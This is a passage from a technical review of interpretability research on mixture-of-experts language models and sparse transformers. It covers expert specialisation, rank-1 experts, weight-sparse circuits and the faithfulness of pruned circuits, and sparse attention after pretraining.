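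The features themselves predict the gate's choices better, with an F1 of 0.73 on gpt-oss-20b. A language model therefore probably loses some information when it turns the features into prose, although the two tests differ.

### How far the findings conflict

Herbst and colleagues found clean neurons inside experts, while Lasy and colleagues found that unrelated features send tokens to the same expert. These findings are compatible because an expert could have one neuron for preprocessor directives and another for spices. Each neuron would be monosemantic even though the expert handles unrelated subjects. Lasy and colleagues make a similar point about the toy model, which measures how experts store features, not why the gate selects an expert.

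Researchers disagree about whether a short label can describe a whole expert. The method of Herbst and colleagues had F1 scores mostly above 0.8 in their own test, but only 0.31 on OLMoE when Lasy and colleagues tested it.

Part of this difference comes from the balance of positive and negative examples. Suppose a label accepts 80% of the positive examples and 20% of the negative ones. Its F1 is 0.80 with ten of each, but falls to 0.55 with 15 positive and 85 negative examples, although the label is just as good. Lasy and colleagues also told their scoring model to be stricter about what counts as a match.

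Herbst and colleagues also wrote and tested their labels only on the 40 snippets with the greatest impact, out of about 62,500. OLMoE selects an average expert for an eighth of all tokens, so nearly every 32-token snippet contains at least one token that the expert processes. A label can therefore describe an expert's strongest effects correctly without covering most of what the expert does. The label "closes LaTeX brackets" might help someone find the part of the model that does this, but it wouldn't help them predict what else would change if they removed the expert.

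### The dispute over specialisation by subject

Researchers disagree about whether experts specialise by subject. Reports on several open models describe experts that are more active on particular domains, but *Mixtral of Experts* found no obvious pattern by topic. Other studies found that the gate's choices depend mainly on the token itself or its grammatical role.

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that models rely mainly on a few generalist experts. They studied three models on MMLU questions from nine subject areas. In the layers they highlight, a group of two to five experts, which they call a standing committee, received between 30% and 70% of the gate's weight across subjects. Switching off the committee in one layer lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-V2-Lite from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer.

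However, Wang and colleagues by default recorded the gate's weights only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same few words, so similar routing there may be weak evidence of how the model processes the subject matter. They also note that they did not systematically compare switching off the committee with switching off random experts or experts with a similar load. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that the committee matters, but not that it matters more than other experts with a similar load.

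#### Similar vectors go to similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain routing by the geometry of the token vectors. If the rows of a matrix P are the gate's vectors for the experts, the scores of any two tokens with vectors h₁ and h₂ satisfy

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖

Tokens with similar vectors therefore get similar scores and usually the same experts. On this account, experts specialise by subject only to the extent that the model gives tokens from the same subject similar vectors. The paper uses a tighter version of this bound and confirms the pattern in five models.

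Very different vectors can also get similar scores, which the inequality does not rule out. Suppose the directions of two unrelated features are the perpendicular unit vectors a and b. If an expert's row in P is a + b, a token vector equal to either a or b gets a score of 1. A linear gate can therefore send two unrelated subjects to one expert, as Lasy and colleagues found.

This geometry also helps explain how load balancing affects specialisation. The paper proves, for a simplified balancing loss, that the gate learns to ignore any direction that all token vectors share. In a small batch from one domain, the shared direction may identify the domain, so the gate learns to ignore the information it would need to route tokens by subject. This could explain why Qiu and colleagues found less specialisation when load was balanced within small batches.

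Routing also changes with context. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" activated mostly the same experts in an everyday text as in computer code, but the overlap shrank in later layers. In deep layers, unrelated prompts sometimes activated almost the same experts while the model processed them, but the overlap fell once the model began generating text. Studies that record routing only while a model processes short questions could therefore miss some specialisation.

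#### Specialised neurons spread over mixed experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made the most recent attempt to settle the dispute by studying neurons and experts together. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, they examined six models on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. They scored each neuron by its activation, the gate's weight for its expert and the length of the vector the neuron adds to the output. For each domain, they then selected the highest-scoring 6.25% of neurons in each layer.

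Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their selected neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Random selections would share about 6%. The gate sending both samples to the same experts explains only part of the overlap within a domain, which was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than if the neurons had been chosen at random within those experts.

For each domain, between 13% and 23% of the experts had a disproportionate share of the neurons selected for that domain alone. Together, these experts held 66% to 83% of such neurons. Their share of the gate's selections was also 4 to 26 percentage points higher for that domain.

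Part of this link is built into the method, because the neuron scores include the gate's weights. Zhou and colleagues therefore also divided each score by how often the gate used the expert. This lowered the median correlation between an expert's share of a domain's neurons and the gate's preference for that domain from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38, but the correlation stayed positive in every model.

This fits most of the earlier findings. Experts serve several domains, so there are no sharp boundaries between them, but the gate still tends to select experts that contain more of a domain's specialised neurons. The neurons also responded to the format of the task. Multiple-choice and free-text versions of the same kind of content shared only about 35% of their selected neurons, a smaller overlap than between two samples in the same format. Tests based only on multiple-choice questions may therefore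 partly measure the effect of the format.

Zhou and colleagues shrank models by removing the least important neurons from all experts. With 75% of the neurons left, the six models kept an average of 91% to 98% of their original performance. On GLM-4.7-Flash, this worked better than a method that removes whole experts, by 2.9 percentage points on average over eleven tasks. Removing whole experts would be a natural way to shrink a model if experts were self-contained modules, so this result suggests that the important divisions inside these models don't coincide with the boundaries between experts.

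### More and smaller experts

If experts mix subjects because there are too few experts, adding more should reduce the mixing. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) tested this in image models with up to 2,048 experts per layer, measuring how much accuracy on each class fell without a given expert. With more experts, the drop was concentrated in fewer classes, so individual experts became more specific.

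Monet, a design for language models, takes this much further with about 262,000 experts. It uses product keys, which match each expert to a pair of keys from two shorter lists, so it doesn't have to store a separate gate vector for each expert. Two lists of 512 keys, for example, are enough for 262,144 experts. According to Lasy and colleagues, Monet's results show that routing becomes more monosemantic with many more experts. They also point out that such designs use more experts than is efficient for a given amount of computation.

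### Making the neurons sparser as well

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) introduce the model MoE-X in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*. They point out that a layer of experts is equivalent to one very wide layer in which the gate sets most neurons to zero. They expect width and sparsity to reduce superposition, because the model has more neurons and fewer of them interfere at once. But almost all the neurons inside a selected expert are usually active.

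MoE-X therefore uses ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, inside each expert. In one experiment, this reduced the number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. The gate also uses each expert's weights to estimate how many of its neurons would be active, and selects the experts with the fewest.

Yang and colleagues trained small models on the written moves of chess games, because the position on the board gives a known set of concepts to look for. The coverage score is the average F1 score of the best neuron for each property of the board. The reconstruction score measures how well the neurons together reproduce the position. All models in the table use the same number of parameters per token.

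| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense with ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Monet, better of two versions | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| PEER, another design with many small experts | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Ordinary mixture, 2 of 8 experts active | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| The same with ReLU experts | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The ordinary mixture did better than the dense model on both measures, while Monet and PEER did worse. Yang and colleagues suspect that product keys are the cause. Many experts share each key, so raising one expert's score also raises the scores of others, and the experts can't specialise independently. They did not test this explanation separately.

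Most of MoE-X's gain over the ordinary mixture came from ReLU, and almost all of it was in reconstruction. The special gate added little. ReLU lowered both scores in the dense model, so sparsity alone isn't enough to improve them.

The mixtures also had four times as many neurons in total as the dense model, which makes it easier to find a good neuron for each property. In a preliminary experiment by Yang and colleagues, a dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer reached a coverage of 0.53, higher than any model in the table. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the number of neurons rather than from routing, although the training settings may have differed.

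The change did little harm to performance on ordinary text. On one collection of web pages, the small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 18.4 for an ordinary mixture and 22.8 for a dense model that used fewer parameters per token. At medium size, MoE-X was slightly better than the ordinary mixture. The perplexity of the small dense model rose to 31.6 when its activations passed through a sparse autoencoder.

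### Experts with a single neuron

The smallest possible expert has one neuron. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained language models with 1,024 such experts in each of eight layers. Each expert computes

E(x) = u · act(d · x)

where the vector d determines what the expert responds to, u is the direction it adds to the output, and "act" is a smooth activation function. They call these rank-1 experts. The gate compares a token with each expert by cosine similarity, after projecting the token into a space of 64 dimensions.

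Ternovtsii and Bilak describe the experts as monosemantic by construction, but their own results don't support this. They looked at the ten words that each expert promotes most and found:

| Type of expert | Share |
|---|---|
| Monosemantic, with all ten words in one category | 15% |
| Moderately polysemantic | 65% |
| Mostly common words and leftover symbols | 12% |
| Responds to one concept and promotes another | 8% |

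The monosemantic group included an expert for European capitals and another for words such as "before" and "after". An expert with only one neuron is easy to inspect, but that neuron can still mix several features.

Some experts did affect the kinds of words associated with them. Shifting the gate towards an expert for time words raised the probability of such words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. Replacing the output vector of an expert for places lowered the probability of place names by 46% on relevant prompts and had no effect on other prompts. Blocking a single expert reduced the expected words by 34% for time and 23% for places, but had almost no effect for numbers or connecting words, because the gate rarely selected those experts on the test prompts. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control because most of the 1,024 experts in a layer are inactive on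 any prompt. The models had at most 84 million parameters and were trained only on Wikipedia articles.

### Does the type of gate matter?

Cosine similarity makes the gate's choices easier to inspect, because each expert has a position that researchers can compare directly with a token's, but it doesn't seem to make the experts more specialised. In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026), Ternovtsii and Bilak trained matched models with a cosine gate and an ordinary linear one, three times each. They used a separate language model to score how similar an expert's tokens are to each other (cohesion) and how distinct they are from other experts' tokens (purity).

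| Gate | Perplexity | Cohesion | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 12.45 | 0.250 | 0.361 |
| Cosine | 12.57 | 0.232 | 0.362 |

The two gates gave nearly the same results, with the linear one slightly better on perplexity and cohesion. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that specialisation depends mainly on how the model is trained. During training, they kept each expert's load between a lower and an upper limit, which reduced the share of unused experts from about 30% to at most 6%.

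Their training also began with one expert per token and switched to four in the third epoch, so that each expert could develop its own role before the model blended outputs. Starting with two experts instead left none unused, but slightly lowered the interpretability scores. The lower scores are what one would expect if blending weakens specialisation, though this is limited evidence from small models. Moving from one expert to four reverses the soft-to-hard order that worked best for attention and logic gates.

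## Transformers trained to keep few connections

A connection is a smaller component than even a one-neuron expert. Each neuron multiplies each value it receives by the weight of its connection, then adds up the results. In an ordinary (dense) network, almost every weight is nonzero, so the neuron blends everything that the previous layer passes on. A weight-sparse network either includes a connection or excludes it by giving it a weight of exactly zero. These two cases are only loosely analogous to soft and hard selection, because connection weights can be negative and need not add to one. A weight-sparse network also has no gate to choose components for each token, as a mixture of experts does. Training determines which connections it keeps, and it uses the same ones for every input.

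In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models with few connections to make them easier to interpret. They reasoned that a network is less able to spread one concept over many neurons if each neuron can read from and write to only a few places.

### How training removes the weights

The models followed the design of GPT-2 and learned to predict Python code. After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Gao and colleagues also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at most points in the network.

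Unlike an argmax, this hard choice lets the gradient through. If a connection carries the value x, and the loss changes at a rate g as the receiving neuron's input changes, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight is gx. The weight does not appear in this expression, so an excluded connection still gets a training signal. But an excluded weight is reset to zero at every step, so a single update has to lift it above the smallest surviving weights. If those are around 0.05 and an update changes a weight by 0.001, the connection can't return. Gao and colleagues believe their method could explore alternative sets of connections more efficiently.

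Removing a connection is hard to reverse, so it is better done late. Gao and colleagues start with a dense network and reduce the number of surviving weights linearly over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. Every connection trains at first, and the network drops a connection only after its weight has had time to grow. This resembles the move from soft to hard selection that helped attention models and logic gate networks, though it works like a top-k gate with a shrinking k rather than a falling temperature. The surviving weights then adapt to the same zeros that the finished model has, so there is no mismatch between training and use.

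Under the linear schedule, the number of remaining weights falls fastest, in relative terms, at the end. If the final share is 0.1%, half of the weights remain a quarter of the way through training, but the last tenfold cut, from 1% to 0.1%, takes only about half a percent of the training steps. Gao and colleagues also increase the step size as weights disappear, and report that gradual removal helps substantially, but only with this increase. They also found that some schedules with a rapid drop in the first few steps reached a similar final loss. On a toy language task, a smooth penalty on the number of nonzero weights did slightly worse than the hard cutoff at every level of sparsity.

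### Finding the circuit for one task

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code, and looked for the smallest circuit for each. Each node in a circuit is a single neuron, a single dimension of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel (dimension) of the residual stream. The edges are the nonzero weights between nodes.

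The search, called pruning, leaves the model's weights unchanged and works as follows:

1. Each node gets a number τ. If τ is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise its activation stays fixed at its average over the training text.
2. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to minimise the loss on the task plus a penalty for every node kept.
3. For the step from "removed" to "kept", the backward pass uses the slope of a sigmoid, as in a straight-through estimator.
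4. At the end, the search adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer.

### A circuit that closes strings

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote has to close with one, and likewise for single quotes. One model's circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine edges. It works in three stages:

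1. Two neurons in the first feedforward layer respond to opening quotes. The detector is positive for both types of quote. The classifier is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends mainly to the opening quote.
3. The head copies the classifier's value to the last token, where a positive value favours a double quote and a negative one a single quote.

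Suppose the opening quote has an attention score of 5, and 20 other tokens have scores and values of 0. Softmax gives the quote a weight of 0.88. If the classifier's value is +1 or −1, the head's output is +0.88 or −0.88. Although the attention is soft, the output keeps the sign of the classifier's value, and the answer depends only on that sign.

Gao and colleagues tested part of this account on all kinds of code. Replacing the query with a constant everywhere raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for removing the head's output, so the simplification keeps most of what the head contributes. The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections are not used for this task. Only some of the nodes had the same meaning across all the training text.

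A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an open-bracket detector over all the text so far, and another head converts the average into a decision. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so the researchers predicted, before seeing any such error, that the model would close a long nested list as if it were a short flat one. The complete model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

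### Smaller circuits at a high price

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with similar losses on the training text and found that the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

Reducing the number of nonzero weights in a model of fixed size makes circuits smaller but raises the loss. Increasing the model's width while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant makes circuits smaller and lowers the loss. With twice as many neurons, for example, each neuron has on average half as many connections, and the nonzero weights can be placed among more possible connections. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.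 Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

Measures other than circuit size also matter, because some nodes carry information in how strongly they are active, as sparse autoencoder features do. One node in the bracket circuit has three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list. Gao and colleagues tried forcing every node in a circuit to take one of two values. This often worked, and generally worked better in models with more nonzero weights, although those models had larger circuits.

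Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying dense blocks of numbers, but the zeros in sparse models are scattered. Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post about the same work, describes the main benefit as certainty that the interactions between features are sparse, which comes at "a terrible cost".

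One way to use sparse models despite their inefficiency is to connect them to dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate activations between the sparse model and an existing dense one. When they changed the sparse model's quote classifier from double to single and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quote. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect.

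### Does the circuit belong to the model?

A small circuit that performs a task may differ from what the complete model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on short stories. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two tasks about pronouns, but only some of them did on a third task, telling questions from statements.

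Drori then pruned a model on a nonsense task: continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about ten nodes. Pruning can therefore assemble a circuit for a task that would not help the model predict ordinary text.

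In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the pronoun for the first person. The two names always had different genders during pruning, so a circuit could also succeed by reading the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the 77 circuits that had passed the original test gave it a probability near zero, so they must have used a shortcut that the full model did not rely on.

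Drori set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average activations, which Drori concedes may be more faithful. The results are evidence against the pruning method, not against training with sparse weights, but they leave open whether the 16-fold difference would remain under a stricter search. The failure on long lists is stronger evidence that a circuit is real, because it appeared in the complete model.

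### What is a single weight for?

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description could identify all the places in ordinary text where one weight matters, so they did not have to choose a task.

They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read these passages and wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions, each in the form of a small program that answers yes or no for every token. To score a description f, they removed the weight everywhere except where f answers yes:

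recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only where f says yes − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

The inverse score is the same quantity with the weight present only where f is false. A description's overall score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse score, so a good description has high recovery and a low inverse score.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring the weight at the "yes" tokens cuts the increase to 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it at the "no" tokens instead cuts the increase to 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is then 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75. A description that labels more than half of all tokens "yes" fails automatically, because a program that always outputs "yes" would otherwise get perfect scores. One weight in the model of Gao and colleagues mattered only at the words "import" and "from", with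 a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

A description can also fit chance features of the passages used to write it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore divided the text into 12 parts, wrote and selected the description using the first, and tested it on the others. In the strictest test, a weight passed only if its average score over ten new parts was reliably high. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

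| Model | Same text | One new part | Ten new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, short stories (Drori) | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, short stories (Drori) | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The paper's summary gives the share for sparse models as 12% to 31%, which matches neither held-out column. The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative, because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same text. On the strict test, the sparse model's share is about six times the other's. The absolute percentages are less certain, because using a different language model to write the descriptions changed them by up to 30 points, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

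Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strict test. Some of these weights may have a role that the programs couldn't express, since most programs used only a token and its neighbours. The descriptions also cover when a weight matters but not what it does. Still, they can be more precise than a label for a neuron. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights include separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

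### Cheaper ways to get sparse parts

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from a trained dense model and approximate a weight matrix W by a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each unit between A and B connects to only a few inputs and a few outputs. The method used less than 1% of the data that comparable methods needed, and it worked on single matrices in a model with 27 billion parameters. When they replaced all the attention and feedforward matrices of GPT-2 at once, the errors accumulated and they had to fine-tune the nonzero values.

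Another option is to keep the connections dense but let only a few neurons fire at a time. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons per feedforward layer, of which only the eight most active could fire on each token. A language model described 100 of the neurons and used the descriptions to predict whether each neuron would fire on new passages. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 66.7% for neurons in a dense model of the same width. The comparison at equal width suggests that most of the improvement came from sparsity. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce one of the small model's predictions.

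Dense models may also be less entangled than this research assumes. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's ordinary feedforward neurons give as sparse a description of its computation as sparse autoencoders do.

### Making attention sparse after pretraining

In ordinary attention, softmax gives every earlier token some weight, so each token has a link to all the tokens before it. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, removed most of these links from models that had already been trained. They added a random on-off gate to each link:

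Aᵢⱼ = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), and 0 otherwise

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼwᵢⱼvⱼ

Here σ is the sigmoid function, qᵢ and kⱼ are the query and key, and wᵢⱼ is the usual softmax weight. A closed gate removes a link. The remaining weights are not rescaled, so a head can attend to no tokens. The gates are trained with Gumbel-softmax.

Training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the loss at a chosen target. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is below the target and eases when it rises above. The model therefore moves from soft attention to a hard choice of links only as fast as it can adapt. Draye and colleagues note that imposing a hard top-k limit on an already trained model breaks its performance.

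| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of text (tokens) | 64 | 512 |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention links left | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, so perplexity rose by roughly 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo-7B. In GPT-2, a head has far less than one link per token on average, so for most tokens it reads nothing.

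Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of attention heads or links that explained 90% of a model's preference for the correct answer. On tasks such as working out who received a gift, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. When GPT-2 continued a repeated sequence of letters, the number of heads needed fell from 61 to nine.

The reduction in heads is better evidence of simpler circuits than the reduction in links, because the training penalised links, not heads, and removed more than 99.5% of the links in the models as a whole. But these circuits belong to a new model, and the most important heads in the sparse and dense versions of GPT-2 overlapped by only 40% to 50%. Studying the sparse version can therefore suggest how the original works but can't establish it. Codebook features had the same limitation.

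### Sparse attention for speed

Some large language models in use also have sparse attention, but its purpose is to reduce computation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduced a version in which a small extra network, the indexer, scores all earlier tokens and the main attention uses only those with the highest scores. According to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), the GLM-5 models use it too. *IndexCache* (2026) gives the limit as 2,048 tokens, so for a text of length L the computation in the main attention grows with 2,048 × L instead of L².

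This saves much computation on long texts but does little for interpretability. With 128,000 earlier tokens, the limit keeps 1.6% of the links, and with fewer than 2,048 it removes none. It would therefore remove no links in the 512-token texts on which Draye and colleagues trained OLMo-7B. Each head still blends up to 2,048 tokens using softmax weights, and every token gets the same limit regardless of how many links it needs.

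Even so, the training follows a similar order. In a short first phase, the model keeps its full soft attention, and everything is frozen except the indexer, which learns to imitate the attention weights. In the second phase, the top-k limit applies and the rest of the model adapts to it. The indexer still learns by imitation, so no gradient has to pass through the hard selection.
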